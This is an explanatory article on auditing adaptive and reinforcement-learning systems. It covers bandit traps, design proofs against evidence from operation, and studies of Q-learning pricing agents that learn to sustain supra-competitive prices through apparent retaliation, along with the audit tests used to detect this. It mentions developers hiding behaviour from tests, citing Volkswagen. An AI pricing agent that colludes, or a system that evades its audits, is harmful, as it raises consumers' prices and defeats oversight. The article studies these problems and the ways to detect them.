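# Auditing adaptive algorithms: how to test systems that change through feedback

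## What an auditor can examine when a system keeps learning

An algorithm is adaptive if its later outputs depend on feedback from its earlier ones. Examples include software that sets new prices based on what sold at the old ones, and a video feed that shows more of whatever its users watched to the end. An audit is a test of a system against a stated criterion by someone who is accountable for the finding. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes retrospective audits, which evaluate past behaviour, from prospective audits, which an auditor runs before deployment or on situations that have not yet come up. Further learning can make either kind of finding out of date. The algorithm may already have replaced the behaviour that a retrospective audit evaluated, and it may change within its first week of use after a prospective audit.

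### Learning from reward

Many adaptive systems use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper on public policy for such systems, uses video recommendation as an example. The program, or agent, chooses videos for a user. The state is the information it bases this choice on, such as the user's viewing history. The action is the choice of a video, and the reward is a number that scores the result, such as the seconds the user spent watching. The policy is the current mapping from states to actions. The learning rule is the procedure that uses rewards to change the policy's parameters, and each change is an update.

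The program's objective is a sum of rewards over time, usually one that gives later rewards less weight: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The designer chooses the reward and γ, and both choices affect what the program does.

The program observes only the results of the actions it takes and has no list of correct ones. It therefore has to divide its time between exploitation, taking the action with the best record so far, and exploration, choosing partly at random to learn what other actions bring. A common method is to exploit with probability 1 − ε and take a random action with probability ε.

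Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017), in *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA technical memorandum, apply this approach to an automatic gearbox. The state consists of the car's speed, the engine's revolutions and the current gear. The actions are to shift up, shift down or stay. The program receives a large reward, divided by the time taken, for reaching 30 metres per second, and a large penalty for any action that would break the gearbox. It needs to try random gear changes to learn. Limiting them makes the car more predictable but can severely limit how well the program learns.

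What an auditor can examine depends on when the algorithm learns. An offline algorithm learns during development and then stops, while an online algorithm keeps learning after deployment.

### Why behaviour changes after release

An auditor observing a system from outside may not be able to tell why it behaves differently in June than it did in May. The same policy may be facing new situations, the learning rule may have changed the parameters in response to feedback, or the developers may have released a new version.

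*Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, a 2022 post by Lambert, Snoswell, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, uses a thermostat to illustrate three kinds of feedback behind such changes. In control feedback, the system responds to what it measures under a fixed rule, as when the temperature drops and the thermostat turns on the furnace. Behavioural feedback changes the rule. A "smart" thermostat, for example, may analyse past temperatures and heat more aggressively in winter. Exogenous feedback passes through the world outside the program's defined task. When the house is warmer, people dress differently and other appliances draw more power, and these changes affect the temperature that the thermostat measures. The post also gives the example of a news recommender that optimises for clicks, which leads editors to write clickbait headlines.

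This classification only partly matches the causes of change. Control feedback explains why a fixed policy acts differently on a cold day, and behavioural feedback explains updates, but new versions are harder to classify. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposes a form of documentation for these systems, counts the updating of a deployed machine learning system as behavioural feedback too. Interconnects' *How all machine learning becomes reinforcement learning* (2021), a blog post, explains why. Large technology companies deploy a model, collect data from the people who use it and train a replacement hours, days or weeks later. The old model influenced what those people did, and therefore the data the new one learns from. The longer the company waits, the more of the next training set the current model has shaped. A release that looks like an engineering decision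 may therefore be part of a slow feedback loop.

Exogenous feedback can change a system's behaviour without changing its code or parameters, because it changes the states that reach the policy. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" when data no longer resemble the training data, but *Reward Reports* treats exogenous feedback as the richer concept because it includes the cause of the shift. The cause matters because, if the system itself brought about the shift, retraining on fresh data may start the same process again.

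Tracing a particular change to its source is hard because, as Lambert and colleagues point out, the current parameters, the stored data and the environment jointly determine how the system develops.

### Four objects of an audit

The word "system" covers several things that an auditor might examine, and a finding about one of them need not hold for another.

The specification is the written description of what the system does: its objective, learning rule, constraints and update procedure. A reviewer can use it to work out what the system may and may not do under any feedback, but it does not contain the policy that feedback has produced so far. Source code has the same limitation. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) observes that, for machine learning, source code exposes the method of learning but not the decision rule that emerged from the data.

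A snapshot is a copy of the policy at one moment, with learning switched off. The same input then gives the same output, so ordinary methods of software testing and proof apply. If the policy chooses its actions without chance, an auditor can check a requirement such as "the program never takes this action in any of these states" and get a definite answer. That answer holds for the copy, but if the original keeps learning, the auditor needs a further argument to apply it to later versions.

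The implemented system is the running code with its current parameters, stored state, data pipeline and surrounding rules. By examining it, an auditor can find where practice departs from the specification. Kroll and colleagues describe a medical radiation device that went into use based on its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed unsafe doses, and six accidents and three deaths followed.

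Auditors usually test an implemented system from outside through black-box access, which lets them send inputs and see outputs but not code or parameters. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least this much access, partly because the evidence is attributable to the system itself and the same test still works after the developer changes the training method. They concede that it reveals nothing about the developers' intentions. If the system learns online, the auditor's own queries may count as feedback and change the system during the test.

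The closed loop is the implemented system together with the environment that it affects and learns from. Testing the software alone cannot establish whether a recommender has turned editors towards clickbait, because that depends on the whole loop, including how editors respond. The evidence often comes from a transcript, which is a deployed system's log of situations, action probabilities, actions and outcomes. A transcript can be incomplete or altered. Kroll and colleagues warn that programs record only the events their developers chose to log, and that anyone with sufficient access can rewrite a log file.

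### The same code on two different offers

A small example shows how much these objects can differ. A shop's program can make each customer one of two offers. Offer A succeeds with probability 0.6 and offer B with probability 0.5, but the program has no access to these rates. It tries each offer once, then always makes the one with the higher observed success rate so far. Researchers call an algorithm "greedy" if it only exploits. They call a problem with several options of unknown value and no changing state a "multi-armed bandit", after the slot machine.

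The first two customers decide a good deal:

| First trial of A | First trial of B | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | A for ever |
| Failure | Success | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | B for ever |
| Success | Success | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | A tie, after which the program may settle on either offer |
| Failure | Failure | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | A tie, until one offer has its first success; then that offer for ever |

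If A fails and B succeeds, A's average is zero and can change only if the program offers A again. B's one success keeps its average above zero however many failures follow, so the program never returns to A. If a thousand shops ran identical copies of this code, and every copy worked exactly as written, about two hundred shops would get stuck on the worse offer in this way and lose, on average, one sale for every ten customers.

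At least a fifth of runs go wrong. If a fair coin settles ties, B has a 5/11 chance of getting the first success after two failures, which adds 0.2 × 5/11, or about 0.09. Some runs that start with two successes also go wrong.

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, describe the two-option trap as a classic example and treat such failures as typical of problems of this type. A longer trial period helps less than one might expect. With ten trials of each offer, A fails all ten only about once in ten thousand runs, but the system can also abandon A if A merely looks worse than B and B keeps its lead. An exercise in Slivkins's textbook, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), is to prove that the chance of abandoning the better option for good is at least proportional to the gap between the two success rates. The suggested proof works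 while the trial period is short enough for bad luck to hide the gap, or up to roughly a hundred trials of each offer for a gap of 0.1. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) likewise reports that the failure probability scales with the gap when people simply follow the evidence to date.

Experimentation by users does not reliably help either. Banihashem and colleagues model people who each make several choices in a row and see everyone's earlier results, like users who prompt an AI system a few times and share what worked. Each person therefore has some reason to explore for their own benefit. In their stylised model, with two options and a small penalty for each attempt, the group still abandons the better option with positive probability, whatever the fixed number of choices per person. They do not claim that this is inevitable. Greedy algorithms can do nearly as well as possible when each decision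 comes with information about the case at hand and the cases are diverse enough, because varied cases provide the information that exploration otherwise would. A reviewer who notices that a specification lacks exploration has found a risk, but needs to know something about the environment to judge its size.

An auditor of one of the two hundred shops could learn from the specification that the trap exists, but not that this shop is in it. A snapshot makes offer B to everyone, which would be the right policy if B were the better offer. The implemented system runs as specified. The transcript contains one failed trial of A and thousands of trials of B, about half of them successful. Nobody could infer from it that A is better, because the program stopped making offer A after that failure. The auditor could get the missing evidence by pooling transcripts from many shops or by making offer A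 to some customers.

### A rule that holds for every history

Suppose we add the constraint that the program must offer A in at least 30% of rounds. One way to enforce this is to check before each round. If the program has offered A fewer than 0.3 × (t + 1) times in the first t rounds, it must offer A next. Otherwise the learning rule chooses freely.

The check keeps N, the number of times the program has offered A, at or above 0.3t after every round t. Before the first round, N and t are both zero, so N ≥ 0.3t holds. Suppose it holds after t rounds. If N is already at least 0.3(t + 1), the requirement will hold after the next round whichever offer the program makes. If N is smaller, the check makes the program offer A, and the new count N + 1 is at least 0.3t + 1, which exceeds 0.3(t + 1). If a shop's learning rule always chooses B, for example, the check makes the program offer A in rounds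 1, 4, 7, 11, 14, 17 and so on.

This argument does not depend on the customers, the success rates or the learning rule, so a reviewer can establish the property from the specification, for every possible history, without running the program. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version. With k options, a designer can guarantee each one a minimum share below 1/k, and the guarantee holds at the end of every round (up to rounding) whatever learning algorithm makes the remaining choices.

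The rule also happens to release the shops from the trap. The program keeps offering A, so A's average approaches 0.6. If the program also kept offering B, which the rule doesn't require, B's average would approach 0.5, and from some point on A would stay ahead. This conclusion assumes that the success rates don't change. If customers tire of A, or a competitor copies it, the 30% share is still guaranteed, but the conclusion that A will stay ahead no longer follows. And if B had been the better offer by the same margin, the shops would lose 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 sales per customer indefinitely under the rule.

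The proof also depends on the code matching the specification. Suppose the server restarts after 1,000 rounds, having offered A in 300 of them, and the restart resets the count of rounds but not the count of A-offers. The program could then pass the check while offering only B for the next 1,000 rounds, which would reduce A's share to 15%. The rule also doesn't specify which customers should get offer A, so a program could comply by making it only to those who are unlikely to want it.

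### Proof from the design or evidence from operation

Kroll and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, use proofs of this kind to build a general case for reviewing designs. They define an invariant as a fact about a program that is true whatever its internal state and input. The 30% share is an example. Testing cannot establish an invariant for most programs, because there are too many possible inputs to try and a result for one input reveals little about similar ones. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, also sets a limit in principle: no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Kroll and colleagues conclude that designers should build programs so that the important invariants are provable from the start.

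They also propose a way to hold an operator to the design that a reviewer saw. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the program that reveals nothing about its content. When a court later obtains the program, it can use the commitment to check that the operator has not swapped it. Gilbert and colleagues also emphasise design, arguing that the risks in reinforcement learning come from the initial specification of the task, so evaluating behaviour afterwards is not enough.

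The opposing view is that learned behaviour exists only in the running system and that evidence about it has to come from there. *Accountable Algorithms* itself contains some of the best support for this view. Kroll and colleagues write that an online learner may update its decision rule after every query, so any disclosure of the rule is "obsolete as soon as it is made". Predicting the learner's behaviour requires the code, the data and the exact course of its interactions with the environment. Van Wesel and Goodloe write that applying traditional static verification to online learners "makes little sense", because further learning invalidates the result, and that these systems have to be verified while they run.

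*Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (Kim, 2017), a law professor's reply to Kroll and colleagues, argues that bias often comes from broader social processes outside the software, and that constraints a designer fixes in advance cannot guarantee its absence. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to verification, which proves that a program matches its specification but not that the specification is lawful, sufficiently detailed or good policy.

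The two positions are closer on the technical points than this suggests. Van Wesel and Goodloe accept proofs that do not depend on data, such as a proof that a learning rule eventually converges. Some of their safety requirements for the gearbox are harder to guarantee than others. "Do not shift down in first gear" mentions only a state and an action, so a monitor can block the forbidden command whatever the program has learned. "Do not let the engine exceed 6,000 revolutions per minute" depends on how the engine responds. If the developers have no model of the engine, they have to learn one from data, and they can then claim at best a probability, for example that the chance of a violation is at most one in 100,000. That figure is reliable only to the extent that the training conditions resemble those on the road. A requirement not to behave erratically is hard even to state formally.

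In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) accepts much of the second position. He maintains that designers can always explain what they built and why they judged it fit for use, but he also wants systems and their assumptions tested in the real world. His example is a credit-scoring system that underrates a minority group. Raising the group's scores to correct this would leave the group worse off if the higher scores mostly brought loans to people who could not repay them, because defaults would rise. A correct proof that the new scores follow the new rule would not reveal this harm.

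Defenders of design review can answer that the design also determines what anyone can later learn from the system's operation. In the shop without the 30% rule, an auditor could not tell from the transcript that A was better. With the rule, the transcript contains hundreds of trials of A. Kroll and colleagues describe their aim in similar terms, as using guarantees made in advance so that review after the fact can work. This answer is strongest where a designer can state the requirement as a limit on actions. The two sides still disagree about how much of what people want from a price, a news feed or a medical treatment can be stated that way.

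## Pricing agents tested with learning switched off

A ban on collusion is hard to write as a limit on actions. A high price may have an innocent cause, and economists generally use "collusion" only for high prices that rivals maintain by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Whether two pricing programs collude therefore depends on what one would do if the other cut its price, which may never happen in normal operation. In a simulation, researchers can switch off learning in two trained programs, force one to cut its price and watch how the other responds. Several groups have done this in the same simulated market, but they disagree about what the results mean.

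### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, set up a market with two firms that sell similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make. In every period both firms set their prices at the same time, and firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, where the final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Its profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁. If both firms charge 1.473, neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price, or in the language of game theory the Nash equilibrium of a single period. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925. By the formula, each firm earns about 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

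Each firm delegates its pricing to a program that uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that stores its estimates in a table. The program chooses among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and the table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. The cell Q(s, a) contains an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging price a in state s and then choosing the best-looking price in every later period. After each period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

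Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over all prices a′ in that state. The learning rate α is 0.15 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. Suppose the cell for undercutting contains 6.40, and the cut earns 0.353 but leads to a state whose highest cell contains 6.00. The new estimate of the cut's value is 0.353 + 0.95 × 6.00 = 6.053, so the cell falls to 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × 6.053, or about 6.35. The program can thus learn that a price cut has bad consequences later.

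The programs start by choosing prices entirely at random, and the probability of a random choice falls to about 2% after a million periods. They have no information about demand, don't communicate and aren't instructed to cooperate. In 1,000 sessions, they settled on prices that raised their profits above the competitive level by an average of 85% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits.

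Later researchers often measure prices instead of profits. The price version of the collusion index is

(mean price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473),

which is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. A mean price of 1.775 gives 0.302/0.452, or about 0.67. At that price each firm earns 0.322, which is 87% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit. An index of 0.67 in prices and a gain of 85% in profits therefore describe much the same outcome, because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

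### A forced price cut

A program that had failed to discover that undercutting is profitable would also keep its price high. To rule out this explanation, Calvano and colleagues let each pair of programs settle, forced one to undercut for a single period, and then let both continue with their learned policies. Economists call this an impulse-response test.

If both firms charge 1.775 and one drops to about 1.60, its profit for that period rises from 0.322 to 0.353, and its rival's falls to about 0.227. In the simulations, the rival then cut its own price, and both prices climbed back to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut its price first lost more during the recovery than it had gained from the cut.

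Calvano and colleagues gave several reasons for calling this a punishment. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut prices further in the next period before raising them again. A system that was only returning to its resting point would not be expected to move away from it first. Learning parameters that produced harsher responses also produced higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, which makes punishment impossible, or gave future profits less weight (a lower δ), which makes punishment a weaker threat. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain was 16%.

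### The same test on 1,024 frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs in this market for two million periods each. They then switched off learning and exploration, which left each program as a fixed table with one price for each of the 225 states, and ran every test on these snapshots. The original pattern reappeared. When they forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs both prices returned to their earlier level or cycle.

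The researchers then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. A rival that punished only cheating would have no reason to respond by cutting its own price, but in 960 pairs the rival's price fell from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and then both prices recovered as before. Epivent and Lambin had already found this response in the same market. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that it does not settle whether the collusion is genuine, since a rule can protect an agreed price by reacting to any departure from it. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, regard the behaviour as compatible with genuine collusion for the same reason, though they find it puzzling that programs should learn it by trial and error.

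In another test, each program faced a scripted "grim trigger" opponent, which cooperated until the program undercut it and then charged the competitive price permanently. Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 (77%) undercut the opponent within four periods and never cooperated again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the programs have no working model of whom they are playing against. The programs' design already implies this, because a frozen table gives the same price for the same two past prices whoever the opponent is. The test does show that the programs don't bring a general caution about retaliation to a new pairing, but a program without that caution could still punish a rival that undercut it.

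Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's main argument concerns the return to high prices. When both policies are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 price pairs, so prices must eventually settle into a repeating pair or cycle, called an attractor. The researchers traced the path from every price pair and found that in 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 paths led to the same attractor. In those 914 cases, prices return to the old level after any disturbance, whatever caused it.

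To see how much of this came from training, the researchers filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and repeated the forced deviation. Prices returned to where they had been in 70.4% of trials, after about 14 periods on average. With trained pairs, they returned in 99.2% of trials, after about five periods. Training makes the return faster and much more reliable, but the return by itself is weak evidence of a strategy because random tables also produce it most of the time.

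Calvano and colleagues reported nearly the same result in 2020. In 92% of their sessions, prices reached the long-run level from every possible state, which they interpreted as showing that the programs could restart cooperation after any disruption. A single attractor is also consistent with that interpretation. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) studies a version of the market with only three prices, using a complete list of the repeated game's equilibria. All 25 equilibria that sustain the monopoly price have one attractor that every state leads to. A single attractor is therefore not evidence against punishment, though it does mean that a return to high prices doesn't prove punishment.

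A 225-state table can represent punishment, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed by building two such tables by hand. One charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold and otherwise cooperates. The other uses its own last price as a memory, so once it starts charging the competitive price it never stops. Against a scripted rival that undercut for five periods, the first table punished for exactly five periods and the second punished permanently. In both tables, high and low prices form clean bands. The learned tables look almost random away from the settled prices, and their responses to the rival's price correlate only weakly with the most profitable response in a single period (the average rank correlation is 0.18).

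### The deviation that pays

Punishment deters undercutting only if undercutting loses money. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first tested undercutting for a single period and found that it lost money in 946 pairs, or 92%, which agrees with the earlier result. On average, the cut raised discounted profit by 0.035 in its own period and lowered it by 0.208 afterwards.

This calculation returns the undercutting program to its learned table after one period, and the program then often takes part in the price war. A firm trying to exploit its rival could choose every later price as well. Because the rival's table is fixed, dynamic programming can find the best plan exactly, using 225 states. The best plan earned 17.5% more than the settled behaviour on average, with a median of 16.2%. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing the best possible response, and both programs were doing so in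 only one pair.

On this account, prices stay high because neither program tries the more profitable plan. As exploration fades, the programs visit only states close to their settled prices, and the cells for other states keep their starting values or estimates from a few visits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso predicted that a finer price grid would weaken coordination by spreading the same exploration over more states, and the index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. This supports the account less than it seems to, because with 100 prices the table has a million cells, and two million periods of training update each cell only about twice on average. The resulting prices may depend more on the starting values than on what the programs learned. When Calvano and colleagues trained programs with 100 prices until their behaviour settled, the profit gain was still 70%.

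The 17.5% also seems to conflict with the 2020 study, in which about half the sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium and the programs lost only 0.2% of their profit on average by not responding optimally. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe the 0.2% measures the loss from a single wrong step, checked only at the prices the pair actually charges. If it instead measures the loss against a complete best plan, the results conflict. The 2026 programs also trained differently, for a fixed time with periodic resets. When the researchers retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4% on average, though five pairs are too few to estimate this precisely.

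### Re-matching strangers

A strategy that a program has learned for itself should still work against a new opponent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this with 2,000 pairings of frozen programs from separate training runs. The index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a fall in the mean price from about 1.775 to 1.53. It fell just as far when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, because they had learned incompatible ways of returning to it.

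Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) had done this earlier with 20 prices in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, and prices fell to about the competitive level. They attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that each policy fits the behavior of one rival. A change in the new rival's production cost that was absent from training also cut the index, by 72% on average.

Profits can largely recover when the programs keep learning after the switch. Calvano and colleagues re-matched their programs with random exploration off but table updates on. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then rose over tens of thousands of periods to somewhat below its original level. The recovery took less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken.

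| Study | Learning after the switch | Measure | Before | Just after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues (2020) | On, without exploration | Profit | 85% | About 20% | Rises to somewhat below 85% |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | Off | Profit | 0.70–0.87 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Eschenbaum and colleagues | On, without exploration | Profit | 0.70–0.87 | Somewhat above 0 | Relatively high |
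| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Off | Price | 0.669 | 0.134 | No further change |
| Eschenbaum and Meylahn | Off | Profit | 0.65 | 0.14 | No further change |

The frozen test measures how a trained policy sets prices when it first meets a new rival, and the learning test measures how it sets prices after adapting to that rival. If a competition authority broke up a pair of algorithms, for example by requiring one firm to retrain, the frozen result suggests that prices would fall at once, and the learning result suggests that they would rise again. How long customers would benefit depends on the length of a period. If re-learning takes 30,000 periods, it would last more than three years for sellers that change prices hourly, but about three weeks for sellers that change them every minute.

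Eschenbaum and colleagues also found a design for which the frozen test gives the opposite result. They let each program see only its own last price, not its rival's. At some production costs the programs still learned to charge high prices, and these prices survived re-matching almost unchanged. A program that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a cut, so direct retaliation could not have protected the high prices that transferred best. Passing a re-matching test therefore doesn't prove that programs punish price cuts. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude from the same result that authorities should watch for firms coordinating on how they design their pricing software.

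### Do firms freeze the policies they deploy?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso defend freezing as realistic because the policy that reaches a market "is the one trained offline". The argument for training offline is mostly about the cost of learning in a live market. The programs of Eschenbaum and colleagues needed over two million periods on average to settle and charged random prices in many of them, which few firms would accept with real customers. But there is little direct evidence of what firms do. Calvano and colleagues wrote in 2020 that firms "presumably" train offline, and that little was known about the software firms use. The experimental study *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites evidence that companies use this class of algorithm and notes that outside vendors increasingly offer self-learning pricing software to small sellers on platforms such as Amazon. Neither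 observation establishes whether the software stops learning once it is live.

Even if firms train their pricing programs offline, they can let them keep learning after deployment. The cost argument applies to random exploration, which a firm can switch off while the program continues to update its estimates from ordinary sales. Both re-matching experiments with learning on did this, and prices recovered in both. Eschenbaum and colleagues themselves think firms would probably not stop learning entirely.

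Some market evidence also points towards continued learning. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that when nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by almost a third, gradually, over about two years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, takes the delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning. That inference is uncertain, because such studies typically cannot identify why margins rose, and station managers may have been adjusting too. Still, a policy frozen before deployment would not by itself explain a gradual rise. Unless auditors have confirmed that updating is off, they can confidently apply results from frozen agents only to the period just after deployment or a change of rival.

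### The case that the collusion is genuine

In 2023, before the frozen-policy audit, Calvano and colleagues published a defence against critics who had found high prices among programs that could not have been colluding. They distinguish genuine collusion, in which programs keep prices high because undercutting would bring retaliation, from spurious collusion, in which the programs miss a chance to earn more. They argue that the difference depends on how the programs explore.

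The test used two firms selling identical products at a unit cost of 1 to customers willing to pay up to 2. One group of pricing programs explored at random. Another started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn, so each price a program tried earned less than expected and the program moved on to another. Programs without memory cannot punish a rival for undercutting them, so they should compete. The random explorers did compete, settling at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, but the programs with inflated estimates settled on much higher prices. When the researchers added memory, the random explorers still competed if they gave little weight to future profits, but earned more than 80% of monopoly profits if they gave future profits a great deal of weight.

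This evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that programs simply never try to undercut, because that alone would not clearly explain why patience matters so much. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found the same pattern in newly trained programs, whose average index rose from 0.20 at a discount factor of 0.1 to 0.65 at 0.95. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran all their tests at 0.95, so they cannot make this comparison. However, the discount factor also changes the effective speed of learning, as Calvano and colleagues pointed out in 2020, so the pattern may not be due to patience alone.

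*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) supports the 2023 position with its own test. Tran and Yu copy a running market, force a price cut in one copy and compare the two. A seller that only maximised its current profit would respond to a rival's cut with one 0.29 to 0.44 times as large. The Q-learning programs responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the cut lost money, so Tran and Yu classify them as punishers.

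Much of the remaining disagreement is about which deviations a punishment must deter. Tran and Yu, like Calvano and colleagues, require that undercutting for one period lose money, and 92% of pairs of frozen programs meet that standard. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require that even the best possible plan of deviation lose money, and almost no pair meets that standard. They concede that the retaliation may stabilise prices against simple undercutting. The weaker standard may be good enough to predict prices in a market where rivals are themselves simple learners, but the stronger one is the better guide when a rival's engineers can study the program and optimise against it.

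Both sides' results may not extend beyond small tables. The argument that prices must eventually repeat assumes a finite number of states and no randomness, and neural networks that set continuous prices need not meet either condition. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which even Q-learning leads to grim-trigger strategies, which Calvano and colleagues never observed in their simulations.

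Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices by reinforcement learning, and what the models learned depended on the rival they trained against. Models that trained against copies of themselves adopted a fixed markup and ignored the other seller. Those that trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high, but did not respond when undercut. Training against a rival that cheated taught some models to match its cuts. Models of the last two kinds could earn equal profits when paired with their own copies, so an auditor who looked only at prices and profits could not have told the two kinds apart. Only the models that matched cuts enforced the high price, and they emerged in only four of nine training runs.

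### Reading a policy as a map

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose an audit that requires less access than source code. The auditor needs to know what information each policy uses and which prices it can choose, and must be able to query each frozen policy for its price in every possible state. In the 15-price market, that takes 225 queries per firm. The auditor can then draw a strategy graph, with a point for each state and an arrow to the state that follows it. The audit does not require data on demand, costs or past prices, or the competitive and monopoly benchmarks. Auditors without this access have to use a seller's deployment records instead, for example in tests based on calibrated regret, a measure of the profit the seller passed up.

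In one competitive equilibrium of the three-price market, all nine states lead directly to the low price. In a typical collusive equilibrium, a deviation leads first to a state in which both firms charge the low price, and from there back to the high price. Almost every path passes through that low-price state. To measure this, Eschenbaum and Meylahn find the state outside the attractor that the most paths pass through, and count the states whose paths include it. They also count the states that lead to the attractor in a single step, and there should be few of these under collusion.

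Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested these measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs that varied in how much weight they gave to future profits. The profit-based collusion index had a correlation of +0.67 with the bottleneck measure and −0.67 with the number of direct routes. Each measure accounts for a little under half of the variation in the index, which is enough to help an authority decide where to look but not to judge a single pair. Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe the method as a screen and offer no threshold for suspicion. It cannot detect collusion sustained by a grim trigger, because prices never recover after one deviation and most of the graph therefore looks competitive. In the three-price market, 27 of the 28 equilibria that the method scores as competitive contain a hidden collusive price of this kind, though learned policies rarely contain one.

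The correlations are with profits, so they do not show whether the bottleneck deters anyone. With learning switched off, the programs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also passed through low prices before returning to high ones, after a price rise as well as after a cut.

The number of states is a practical obstacle. Three firms, 15 prices and a memory of two periods give 15⁶ states, or about 11 million. The authority must also confirm that the policy it queried is the one in use. The cryptographic commitment that Kroll and colleagues proposed could confirm this for a fixed policy, but a seller whose program kept learning would have to issue a new commitment after every update, and the authority would have to redraw the graph each time.

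### Faster learners

Critics of the 2020 experiment often pointed out that it was slow. A million periods is more than a century if prices change hourly. Q-learning is slow because each observation updates a single cell and leaves the estimates for neighbouring prices unchanged. Frick replaced it with soft actor-critic learning, in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses prices, so each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices. The method also explores more in situations where its estimates are uncertain.

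In the same stylised market, these programs could reach stable high prices in about 50,000 periods (roughly six years of hourly pricing), though less dependably. In 36% of Frick's simulations, the learned responses made one-period deviations unprofitable. In the others, prices were high without effective punishment, and the profitable deviations typically gained only hundredths of a percent. Frick's test uses one-period deviations, and the frozen Q-learning programs also passed that test in most pairs, so the 36% does not show that these newer programs would withstand a rival that planned several moves ahead.

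## Checking pricing algorithms from their own deployment records

A competition authority may not be able to get a frozen copy of a seller's program to test. But a live program can log its prices and sales, and researchers at Northwestern University have proposed a statistical test for collusion that uses only this log.

### Reading the code or running it

Under current US law, high prices alone do not make sellers liable for collusion. Courts look for evidence of an agreement, partly because they cannot read the sellers' minds. Programs are easier to inspect, and in 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington discussed prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties. An authority could look for those properties by reading the source code (static checking) or running the program on simulated inputs (dynamic testing). Hartline, Long and Zhang object to both methods in *Regulation of Algorithmic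 Collusion* (2024).

Reading code requires expensive experts, may expose the developer's trade secrets and, for a neural network, reveals little about behaviour. In a follow-up paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) mention a version that avoids reading code by hand. The authority would write a formal specification that excludes collusion, and every seller would submit a machine-checkable proof that its program meets that specification. Writing the specification would be difficult because economists disagree about what counts as collusion, even between two programs that each fit in a table of 3,375 cells.

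An authority could use dynamic testing by publishing a standard set of test cases and prohibiting any program that fails them. Hartline, Long and Zhang note that there are too many possible inputs to try, and that the inputs a program receives in the market may differ from the ones the authority thought of. A developer could also hide the collusive behaviour from the test. They cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly during emissions tests but not on the road.

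These objections are weaker for small programs, such as the 225-state tables that the strategy-graph audit can query completely, and stronger for programs that keep learning, because the test inputs can change them.

### What a seller could have earned

Hartline, Long and Zhang test for competitive behaviour instead of defining collusion. Under their test, a seller is competing if it charges roughly the most profitable price given its rivals' prices. The audit measures how far the seller's record falls short of this standard.

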